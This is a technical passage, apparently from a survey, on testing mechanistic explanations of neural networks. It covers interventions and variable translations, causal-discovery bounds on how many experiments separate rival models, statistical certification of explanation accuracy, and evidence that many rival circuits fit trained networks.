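- A soft intervention installs a new mechanism, such as making Y true if X is 5 or less.
- An interventional turns the existing mechanism into a new one, such as reversing whatever answer Y's mechanism gives.

Here the soft intervention and the interventional have the same effect when first applied. Repeating the soft intervention changes nothing, but repeating the interventional restores the original mechanism.

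Interventionals include every possible way of altering a model's mechanisms, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues single out sets of them that behave like hard interventions. In such a set, which they call an intervention algebra, two interventions on different variables have the same effect in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Reversing Y's answer fails the second condition. Fixing one digit of a long number and leaving the others unchanged satisfies both, so each digit can serve as a variable.

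They then extend exact transformation to interventionals, which allows for translation, a one-to-one recoding τ of a model's variables. Let F stand for all the original mechanisms applied to a state at once. The translated model's mechanisms are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

The translated model decodes the state, applies the original mechanisms and encodes the result. Fixing a variable in the translated model corresponds to an operation on the original model that applies the original mechanisms, encodes the result, overwrites the chosen variable and decodes again.

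They prove that a translation is always an exact transformation for these interventions. A state v solves a model if every variable has the value that its mechanism gives it. Under the counterpart intervention, v solves the original model if

v = τ⁻¹(overwrite(τ(F(v))))

Applying τ to both sides gives

τ(v) = overwrite(τ(F(v))) = overwrite(F*(τ(v)))

which is the condition for τ(v) to solve the translated model with the chosen variable fixed. Because τ is one-to-one, the argument also works in reverse.

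Researchers often translate first and then group the new variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation ("same" or "different"). Researchers found no match between groups of its units and an algorithm that compares the pairs one at a time, but they did find a match after rotating the values in a hidden layer.

### Two circuits for comparing pairs

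Geiger, Harding and Icard's comparison of two circuits with four binary inputs shows how much difference a translation can make. The function same(x, y) is 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they differ.

Circuit M has these mechanisms:

- B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)
- C = same(B₁, B₂)

Circuit M* has these:

- D₁ = same(A₁, A₂)
- D₂ = same(same(A₁, A₂), same(A₃, A₄))
- C = D₂

Suppose M* is the network and M is the proposed explanation. B₁ and D₁ have the same mechanism and the same value on every ordinary run, so the obvious map takes B₁'s value from D₁. Testing this map means fixing both variables at 0 or both at 1 and comparing the outputs.

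| First pair | Last pair | No intervention | M, B₁ = 0 | M*, D₁ = 0 | M, B₁ = 1 | M*, D₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Fixing D₁ never changes the output of M*, because nothing depends on D₁. For each value D₁ is fixed to, M wrongly predicts a change on 8 of the 16 inputs. M also fails under interchange interventions on D₁. Its prediction is right only if the first pairs in the base and source inputs are both matching or both non-matching. This happens half the time, so M has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 0.5, and a researcher would normally reject it.

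Now read M's variables from M* in a different way:

- B₁ = D₁
- B₂ = same(D₁, D₂)

This recoding loses no information. It maps the pairs (D₁, D₂) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (B₁, B₂) = (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and D₂ = same(B₁, B₂) recovers the original. On an ordinary run, D₂ records whether the two comparisons agree, so same(D₁, D₂) gives the result of the last comparison. The translated circuit therefore has exactly M's mechanisms.

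To find what fixing B₁ at a value b means in M*, follow the recipe for translations:

1. Apply M*'s mechanisms and encode the result. This gives B₁ = same(A₁, A₂) and B₂ = same(A₃, A₄).
2. Overwrite B₁ with b and leave B₂ alone.
3. Decode. D₁ is now b, and D₂ = same(B₁, B₂) = same(b, same(A₃, A₄)).

If b is 1, D₂ becomes same(A₃, A₄). If b is 0, it becomes the opposite, which is 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. The same steps give the other counterparts.

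| Intervention on M | D₁ in M* | D₂ in M* |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ fixed at 0 | fixed at 0 | 1 if A₃ and A₄ differ |
| B₁ fixed at 1 | fixed at 1 | 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal |
| B₂ fixed at 0 | unchanged | 1 if A₁ and A₂ differ |
| B₂ fixed at 1 | unchanged | 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal |
| B₁ fixed at b and B₂ at b′ | fixed at b | fixed at same(b, b′) |

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the case where B₁ is 0, but they fix D₁ at 1 and make D₂ equal to same(A₃, A₄), which is the intervention for B₁ = 1. This slip does not affect their conclusion.

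With the recoded interventions, M* outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 down the rows of the earlier table when B₁ is 0, and 1, 0, 1, 0 when B₁ is 1. Both sequences match M's outputs, so M's score rises from 0.5 to 1 although neither circuit has changed.

These interventions must take account of the mechanisms already in place. Suppose a researcher fixes B₂ at 1 and then B₁ at 0. M outputs 0 because the two values differ. In M*, the first step makes D₂ equal to same(A₁, A₂). If the second step replaced this mechanism with "1 if A₃ and A₄ differ", the output would wrongly depend on the last pair of inputs. The recoded intervention instead modifies the mechanism that D₂ has after the first step, fixing D₂ at 0.

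M fits M* only if the researcher changes both the map and the kind of intervention permitted. With the recoded map alone, fixing D₁ at 0 still corresponds to fixing B₁ at 0 under Beckers and Halpern's rule, because states with D₁ = 0 can have either value of B₂. M therefore fails on the same inputs as before.

### Two perfect scores without a common test

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues score inexact explanations over a weighted set of interventions, all of which must have a counterpart under the map ω. Because ω is specific to each explanation, two explanations with different maps can be scored on different interventions.

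Suppose, for example, that the network is wired like M* and two researchers test it. One proposes M* with the plain map, and the other proposes M with the recoded map. Each can fix one or both of their explanation's internal variables in eight ways, and all eight predictions are correct. Only the four interventions that fix both variables make the same changes to the network for both researchers. In the other four, the first researcher fixes D₁ or D₂ by itself, while the second rewires D₂. The two explanations make the same predictions for the four shared interventions, and neither has passed the other's remaining four tests.

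The same intervention tested both rival explanations of the digit-adding network because each located its intermediate sum at L1. Each explanation therefore implied a prediction about the effect of replacing the activations at L1, and the two predictions could conflict. If one explanation had located x + y at L1 and the other had located y + z at L2, each researcher could have tested only the location in their own explanation.

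A common test would start from the network instead of from either explanation:

1. List the changes to make, described in the network's own terms, such as "give these units the values they have on that other input".
2. Use each explanation's map to translate every change, and write down its prediction or note that it gives none.
3. Make the changes and compare the results with the predictions.
4. Report how often each explanation was right, and also how many of the changes it covered.

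The last step matters because an explanation can be perfectly accurate by covering very little. For example, the explanation "the output is whatever the network outputs for this input" is always correct for ordinary runs, but it doesn't predict the effect of any internal change.

The list for M and M* could include "fix D₁ at 0 and leave D₂ alone", for which M* correctly predicts no change in the output. Under the recoded map, this intervention sets B₁ to 0 and makes B₂ depend on all four inputs. Fixing M's variables at constants cannot do that, so M gives no prediction unless rewiring M is also permitted, in which case its prediction is also correct. A common test of this kind would never reveal a contradiction, because one explanation is a translation of the other. It would only show that they cover different changes when each is limited to fixing its own variables. The gap in M's coverage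 counts against M only if fixing D₁ is a better test than the recoded intervention, which depends on whether some interventions are privileged.

An explanation includes a statement of where its parts lie in the network, so M with B₁ read from D₁ is a different explanation from M with the recoded map. The experiment that fixes D₁ rules out the first but not the second. A researcher who reported only that "the network does not compute M" would be claiming more than the experiment established.

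### Comparing explanations through their implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare explanations without matching their variables directly. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition has three parts:

- Choose a network architecture and a class of permitted alignment maps.
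- An implementation of an explanation is any set of mechanisms for that architecture that the explanation fits, within a chosen error, under at least one permitted map.
- The distance between two explanations is the distance between their sets of implementations. Find how far each implementation of one explanation is from the nearest implementation of the other, do the same in the opposite direction, and take the largest value. Two explanations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen limit.

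The set of implementations is usually far too large to list. Sun and Toneva's main result relates the distance to something researchers can measure, which is how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into the other's and back. They prove an upper and a lower bound:

distance ≤ spread₁ + spread₂ + difference in activations + error terms

distance ≥ (difference in activations − error terms) ÷ (1 + L)

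The spread of an explanation, called its interpretive compression, is the largest distance between two of its implementations. L measures how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes slightly. The error terms cover differences between the networks' outputs and how imperfectly the activations summarize the computation.

A large difference in activations therefore shows that two explanations differ, provided that L and the error terms are small. Similar activations are weaker evidence of equivalence. A very simple explanation may have many dissimilar implementations, which makes its spread large and the upper bound uninformative.

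Sun and Toneva also turn the idea into an algorithm, Congruity, which can be run without knowing the explanations. It produces variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if the network's own variants are always the closer match, and 1 if the other network is closer half the time.

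They tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell them apart by their outputs. Networks with the same algorithm had high Congruity scores. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting networks. This is good evidence that the method can detect known differences, at least on a small task with algorithms chosen in advance.

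Sun and Toneva then applied it to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using sentences that the model must complete with the right person's name. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. These scores agree with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which components to alter, so the agreement is not a fully independent check.

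The proposal still depends on interventions. According to Sun and Toneva, the level at which Congruity compares explanations "depends wholly on the interventions" that produce the variants. They also prove that some level of detail has to stay fixed. For any two circuits with the same outputs, a larger network can run both side by side and average their outputs, and both circuits are then correct explanations of that network. So if any level of detail were allowed, all models with the same input-output behaviour would be equivalent.

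The definition also depends on the class of maps. Suppose the architecture has four inputs, two internal variables and an output, and the class contains only the plain map, which leaves every variable unchanged. Then the only implementation of M is M itself, and the only implementation of M* is M* itself. The two circuits give their second internal variable different values on 8 of the 16 inputs, so the distance between the explanations is greater than zero. If the class also contains the recoding of D₂, which turns each circuit into the other, both circuits are implementations of each explanation. The distance is then zero, so M and M* are equivalent.

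## How many interventions it takes to separate rival causal models

Researchers in causal discovery, who use data to work out which variables cause which, know exactly how many interventions it takes to separate certain kinds of rival models. They draw each model as a graph without loops, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y.

### Chains, forks and one added intervention

Three graphs can link X to Y and Y to Z without making Y a common effect of the other two:

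- the chain X → Y → Z
- the fork X ← Y → Z
- the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z

In all three, X and Z are usually correlated, but once Y is known, X gives no further information about Z. The graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same patterns of observational data. The collider X → Y ← Z is not equivalent to them, because there X and Z are independent until Y is taken into account. In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other.

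*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) extends this definition to sets of interventions. Randomizing a variable removes the influence of its causes, so it deletes every arrow into that variable. Two Markov equivalent graphs remain equivalent under a set of interventions if, after each intervention, the same pairs of variables are linked in both graphs. The table lists the links that remain after each intervention.

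| Intervention | Chain | Fork | Reversed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | X–Y, Y–Z | X–Y, Y–Z | X–Y, Y–Z |
| X randomized | X–Y, Y–Z | Y–Z | Y–Z |
| Y randomized | Y–Z | X–Y, Y–Z | X–Y |
| Z randomized | X–Y | X–Y | X–Y, Y–Z |

Under observation alone, the chain, the fork and the reversed chain are in the same equivalence class. Randomizing X as well separates the chain from the other two, which remain equivalent. Randomizing Y instead separates all three.

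The theorem assumes that each variable is left unmanipulated in at least one experiment. If a researcher randomizes X in every experiment, "Y causes X" and "X and Y are unrelated" predict the same data, although observation alone would have distinguished them. The rule that adding interventions can only remove explanations still holds, because here the intervention replaced the observation rather than adding to it.

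For a longer line of p variables, the class has p members, one for each variable that could be the ultimate source. Randomizing the middle variable settles the direction of at least half the links. With 101 variables, at most 50 candidates remain after the first experiment, then 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, so six well-chosen experiments are enough.

### How many experiments are enough

A line is an easy case. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how many experiments will identify any graph on N variables. They count what each experiment reveals about each pair:

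- If it randomizes exactly one of the two, it shows whether that one directly causes the other.
- If it randomizes neither, it shows whether they are linked, but not always in which direction.
- If it randomizes both, it reveals nothing about the link between them.

Each pair of variables needs one experiment that randomizes one variable but not the other, and a second that either does the reverse or randomizes neither. If each experiment may randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables, and that many are needed in the worst case.

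Randomizing many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so each pair gets a directional test, in which one variable is randomized and the other is not. But variable 111 is randomized in all three experiments, so its pairs still need a test with neither variable randomized. A fourth experiment that only observes the variables provides this test. For N variables, the general bound is log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down.

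In an intermediate case, with 1,024 variables and at most 16 randomized at a time, 128 experiments are enough. Eberhardt and colleagues give a formula that yields 191, and they state that this many are necessary in the worst case. The smaller design places the variables on a 64 by 64 grid, with 16 in each row and each column, and each experiment randomizes the variables in one row or one column. Any two variables differ in their row or their column, so the experiments test each pair in both directions.

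The number of experiments needed depends on the kind of intervention as well as on how many variables each one changes. *Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, considers soft interventions, which alter a variable without cutting it off from its causes, such as adding $10,000 to a person's existing income. Suppose X and Y are linked, and a coin toss decides whether to alter Y in this way. X will vary with the coin if Y causes X, but not if X causes Y. One experiment can do this for many variables at once, each with its own coin, because soft interventions leave the existing causal links in place.

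| Permitted in each experiment | Experiments needed for 1,024 variables in the worst case |
|---|---|
| one hard intervention | 1,023 |
| one soft intervention | 1,023 |
| any number of hard interventions | 11 |
| any number of soft interventions | 1 |

The single soft experiment needs more data because the researcher must run more statistical tests and control for more variables in each. It also does not remove correlations caused by an unmeasured common cause.

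All these counts assume no unmeasured common causes, no feedback, and a researcher who knows exactly which variables are independent of which. They also assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain only the independences the graph implies. Two causal paths that exactly cancel would violate faithfulness.

Without the first assumption, even an unlimited number of experiments may not separate rival models. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, constructs models with three measured variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, u and v. No experiment on x, y and z can distinguish the models, but an experiment that also set u and v would show that x directly causes z in one of them. Whether the models count as equivalent therefore depends on which variables a researcher can intervene on.

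### When the variables are unknown

Causal discovery usually starts from a list of variables, but a researcher looking for the algorithm inside a neural network has to find both the variables and the causal relations between them.

Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, study this harder problem. Each observation is an unknown mixture of hidden variables, much as a photograph mixes the positions of the objects in it. The data consist of pairs, one observation from before an intervention and one from after it, and the researcher does not know which variables the intervention changed. Given the sets of variables on which interventions can fall, their theorem gives the level of detail that the researcher can recover:

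1. For each set, list the variables that an intervention on it cannot affect. These lie outside the set and are not downstream of anything in it.
2. Put two variables in the same block if every list contains both of them or neither.
3. Draw an arrow from one block to another wherever the original graph has an arrow between their members.

Every model that produces the same data is a more detailed version of this coarser one.

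Their example has five variables. Variable 5 causes 3, which causes 4, and neither 1 nor 2 is downstream of any of these.

| Intervention falls on | Variables it cannot affect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2 |

Variables 1 and 2 are on every list, 5 is on the first two, and 3 and 4 are on none, so the blocks are {1, 2}, {5} and {3, 4}. Variable 5 has its own block even though no intervention targets it alone. A second theorem guarantees that variable 3 can also be recovered separately if it is a single real number, but doesn't guarantee that its causal relation to variable 4 can be recovered.

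Permitting an intervention on variable 4 alone puts 3 and 4 in different blocks, because the intervention cannot affect 3. Variables 1 and 2 stay in the same block until an intervention affects one but not the other.

Li and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that the coarser model is in some sense the real one because it is the simplest that the data support. Permitting the intervention on 4 changes the simplest supported model from three blocks to four, but it doesn't change the system that produced the data.

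Correctly identifying a block doesn't fix the coordinates inside it, so two researchers could describe the block {3, 4} with different pairs of numbers. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that recoding a block internally, or moving its coordinates to new positions, preserves every explanation in which each variable has its own block and interventions set whole blocks, provided the alignment map is updated to match.

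Under any other recoding, at least one hard intervention stops being hard. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are separate on-off blocks, and a researcher replaces X₁ with a variable that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ. Fixing the old X₁ at 0 now means copying X₂ into the new variable, which is not a hard intervention. The recoding that turned circuit M* into circuit M also needed a different kind of intervention, because it mixes two variables in the same way.

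### Testing a random sample

The results so far concern what a permitted set could distinguish if researchers ran all of it with unlimited data. In practice they draw interventions at random and count the failures. Suppose that an explanation fails on a share r of the permitted set, weighted by how often each intervention comes up. The chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with n passes at 95% confidence:

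r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 passes and no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%.

This never reaches zero. If the permitted set contains M equally likely interventions and the explanation fails on only one, its failure rate r is 1/M, and ruling that out takes about 3M random draws. Trying every intervention once would take only M trials.

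Rare failures can also be the important ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues' two models with a hidden switch disagree only when all the other variables are 0. With 20 such variables, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin, a random test has about a one in a million chance of separating the models. A thousand random tests would almost certainly miss the difference, while a researcher who knew about this case could find it with one test.

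He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, generalize this calculation to any claim about a mechanism. They define a distance D*, which is the amount of information that each trial provides, on average and with the best choice of trials, for telling the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. A procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and that wrongly confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

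log(1/α) ÷ D*

trials. At α = 0.05 this is about 3/D*. The rule for random tests is a special case. Suppose an explanation never fails and the claim is that its failure rate is below r. The nearest falsifying mechanism passes each test with probability 1 − r, so D* is −log(1 − r), or roughly r, and the researcher needs about 3/r tests.

If D* is zero, no number of trials will separate the two models. He et al. give the example of a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a one-way chain that produces the same output probabilities as the network for every input. Experiments that only set the input and read the response can't distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

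When a claim depends on which of two candidates scores higher, the information per trial shrinks with the square of the gap between their scores, so a gap one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many trials. Claims about the smallest circuit that clears a threshold involve near ties, so they need many trials. When He and colleagues estimated scores from only 100 prompts, they accepted false claims near the threshold 38% of the time. They also predicted how much testing 223 claims about circuits in language models would need before running the tests. They certified 220 of the claims, and about nine in ten of those needed an amount of testing within the predicted range.

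Sun and Toneva's measure of distance between explanations requires estimating an explanation's spread. They bound the number of interventions needed for this estimate in terms of how many small regions are needed to cover all the explanation's implementations. An explanation with many dissimilar implementations therefore needs more interventions.

### Checking results before the testing is finished

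The 3/n rule assumes that the researcher chose n in advance and drew every intervention from the same distribution. Many researchers instead check the score as results come in, stop when it seems good enough, or concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail. Each extra check increases the chance that a lucky run will mislead them.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the usual margin of error with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true score. The guarantee therefore holds no matter when the researcher stops.

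One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes. This keeps the total risk within 5% but makes the intervals wider than necessary. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

A second method uses betting. For each possible value of the true score, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value as results arrive. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The method rules out a value if the gambler betting against it reaches $20. When results hardly vary, gamblers betting against wrong values win steadily, and the interval of remaining values narrows quickly.

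In one case in Asiaee's experiments, the explanation is the whole network, so it never fails. The fixed-sample figures in the table follow from the formula (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Accuracy to establish | Sample size fixed in advance | Betting | Dividing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 29 | 64 | 889 |
| at least 95% | 59 | 125 | 4,172 |

With betting, the freedom to stop at any time costs about twice as many tests.

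A researcher who mostly tests interventions where an explanation is likely to fail would normally underestimate its accuracy. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result. If the researcher tries an intervention twice as often as the original distribution would, each result counts half as much, so the average still describes the original permitted set. The researcher must still draw a share of the interventions from the original distribution, which keeps any weight from becoming very large. In small comparisons with five runs each, ordinary random sampling had a lower median number of tests than targeting, both for confirming a good explanation and for rejecting a poor one.

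The main experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were smaller networks that kept some of the 512 units in one hidden layer, and the tests swapped units' values between two images. Asiaee varied the probability of swapping each unit. These are the accuracies for explanations that kept 256 units:

| How the explanation was made | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
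|---|---|---|
| removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| removing units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With a swap probability of 0.1, 64 tests were enough to establish that the best explanation was at least 90% accurate. With a swap probability of 0.5, no explanation that left out any units reached 90%. More tests would not reconcile these results, because each is accurate for a different set of permitted interventions.

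Asiaee also tested circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Five circuits, with 3 to 13 heads, each restored 96% or 97% of the model's normal preference for the correct name. All five passed a 95% threshold, the largest circuit after 357 tests and the smallest after 840. The certificates make it unlikely that any circuit passed by luck, but they give no reason to choose one over another. Asiaee describes the method as a way to estimate a chosen score reliably, not to find out whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

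The guarantee was checked in 500 simulated evaluations. In each one, the results were examined after every ten tests, and testing stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The betting interval contained the true score 96.6% of the time, compared with the guaranteed 95%.

### What changes when the wiring is known

A neural network's designers know its wiring. In an ordinary feed-forward network, effects run only from earlier layers to later ones, so nobody needs an experiment to tell a chain of units from a fork. Eberhardt and colleagues say the bounds of N − 1 and log₂(N) + 1 experiments don't apply when prior knowledge rules out some graphs, as it does here. Two of their assumptions still hold unusually well, since there is no feedback within a single pass and there are no hidden common causes if the researcher can record every unit.

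Faithfulness often fails, meaning that some variables are independent in ways the graph does not imply. For example, if Y copies X and Z copies Y, any one of the three determines the other two. X and Y are then independent given Z, which the chain X → Y → Z does not imply. Hauser and Bühlmann exclude such cases by assuming that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. They conjecture that their criterion holds without this assumption, but a method that infers the graph from observed independences would still go wrong here. Intervening on Y and observing Z avoids this problem.

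Interpretability researchers may know how a network is wired without knowing the variables of the explanation, so their problem is closer to the one Li and colleagues study. A researcher who patches a network also knows which units changed, and Li and colleagues mention activation patching as a source of before-and-after pairs. But their theorem requires a smooth map, with a smooth inverse, from the hidden variables to the whole observation. Most explanations of a network deliberately leave out much of its state, and on-off variables don't vary smoothly, so the theorem doesn't directly show which explanations a set of patches can identify.

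Sampling bounds require none of these assumptions about graphs, only a score with known limits and a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input and intervention, so one failed test rules out an exact fit.

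## What happened when tests on trained networks were made stronger

The network in which Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 explanations has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, so the count reflects how many explanations pass the tests rather than how many a partial search happened to find.

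They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in those circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete labellings per circuit. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms chosen by hand and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables. This search found 159 alignment maps with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

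| Count | Interventions the test allowed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 85 circuits | deleting everything outside the circuit at once | other replacement values, and any change inside the circuit |
| 535.8 labellings per circuit | none beyond that deletion | changing one neuron while leaving its neighbours alone |
| 159 maps | giving one variable's neurons their values from another input | changing two variables together, and changing neurons outside the map |

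### Four labellings that two swaps would separate

The labellings make up almost all of the 45,000 explanations, and they faced the weakest test. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit in a second XOR network of the same size. Four of the 24 agree about every neuron except the output. Call the two neurons that feed the output P and Q. On ordinary inputs P is 1 when the inputs match and Q is 1 when they differ, so P and Q are always opposites. The four labellings give the output neuron different gates:

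| Output is 1 when | Ordinary inputs | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 1, Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is 0 or Q is 1 | XOR | 1 | 1 |
| P is 0 | XOR | 1 | 0 |
| Q is 1 | XOR | 0 | 1 |
| P is 0 and Q is 1 | XOR | 0 | 0 |

Two interchange interventions would produce the missing combinations. Running the network on (0, 1) and overwriting Q with its value from (0, 0) makes both neurons 0. Running it on (0, 0) and overwriting Q with its value from (0, 1) makes both 1. No two rows of the table match, so at most one of the four labellings can pass both tests, which means they only appeared to be equivalent.

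The search that started from algorithms did use interchange interventions, and it left far fewer candidates. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth, and only four had a valid map. Two of the four are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Their variables map to the same neurons and differ only in which state counts as 1. No intervention could distinguish them, because they are the same explanation with its labels reversed.

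For the same network, one search found 12 maps and the other found 114,230 labellings. The stronger test explains only part of this difference, because the two searches also considered different kinds of candidates.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Larger networks had more explanations under both tests. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 labellings and 8 maps. With five per layer, the medians were 910,000 labellings and 3,700 maps. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one map, and none had exactly one labelling. The labelling counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

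Training one network to compute several logic gates in parallel had the opposite effect. Both counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then stopped changing significantly. The researchers had expected the fall, because a network with several tasks has fewer neurons available for each.

Changes to training made less difference. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of labellings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of maps hardly changed.

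Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They detached its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, and fed them the activations that real images produced. This small part contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the rest of the network contains even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The test again deleted everything outside the circuit and checked only the output, so this test still accepts many circuits on more realistic data. The result doesn't show how many of the 3,209 would pass a swap test.

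### Varying what replaces the deleted parts

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) strengthened the circuit test by varying the values that replace everything outside the circuit. It used a verifier, a program that can prove a claim about every value in a continuous range. The circuits came from four image-recognition networks and had already passed with zeros or averages as replacements. The verifier checked whether each circuit still matched its network for all the values that the omitted parts could take across a region of inputs.

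Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation passed the wider test, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. Circuits found with the verifier's help were guaranteed to pass and were about the same size, but on one dataset each took about 90 minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second without the verifier. These figures show how often a single circuit fails the wider test, but not how many rival circuits for the same behaviour would pass it.

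A toy network in the same paper helps with that question. It has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

- v₁ copies the input x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both copy the input x₁
- v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when the inputs differ
- v₆ is always 0

Most of these cancel out, and the output always equals x₂. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both reproduce it, and neither can lose a component. Whether they survive depends on where the replacement values come from:

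| Replacement values | {v₁} | {v₂, v₄} | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | passes | passes | passes |
| all from one other input | passes | passes | passes |
| from several inputs at once | fails | fails | passes |

If the replacement values all come from a single input, they still cancel and the tie remains. If they come from different inputs, they need not cancel, and then only the five-component circuit and the whole network pass. Hadad and colleagues also prove more generally that, when values from different inputs can be mixed and the replacement values cover the tested inputs, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, and a one-by-one search always ends at a circuit with no removable part.

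### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit in GPT-2 and then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. On the name-completion task this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, only 96 of them shared. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit favoured the right name every time. Across twenty searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

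Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in normal operation, but their own removal test fits badly with that conclusion. When they cut the smaller circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to about 46%, near chance, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. In the OR network, removing one copy leaves the other working, but here the second circuit failed to take over. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is silenced.

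Searches found more similar circuits when the circuits had to pass a stricter test. With one search method, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word.

Searches also found fewer rival circuits when the inputs were more varied. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a circuit of only three connections that scored 86.7% by itself. Removing those connections from the circuits they had found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When they searched again with the three connections banned, they found good circuits for each order of the names separately, but none that scored above 80% on a set of prompts that included both orders.

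The number of simultaneous changes also mattered. Cutting any one of the three connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who cut one connection at a time would have concluded that all three were unimportant. This pattern is odd because the three connections form a single path from input to output, rather than three parallel copies, so a second cut should have no further effect. Their parts must therefore also act through other routes.

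Not every wider test had a large effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues combined noising with denoising and compared the circuits found by repeated searches. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the name-completion task, adding denoising meant that two runs differed on about 22 fewer connections on average with one method and 90 fewer with another, out of a possible 2,000.

### When zeros and borrowed values disagree

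Sometimes the verdict changes because researchers replace one kind of intervention with another, without increasing the number permitted. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives the clearest case. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected twelve neurons per question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, measuring how far the model scored the right answer above the wrong one.

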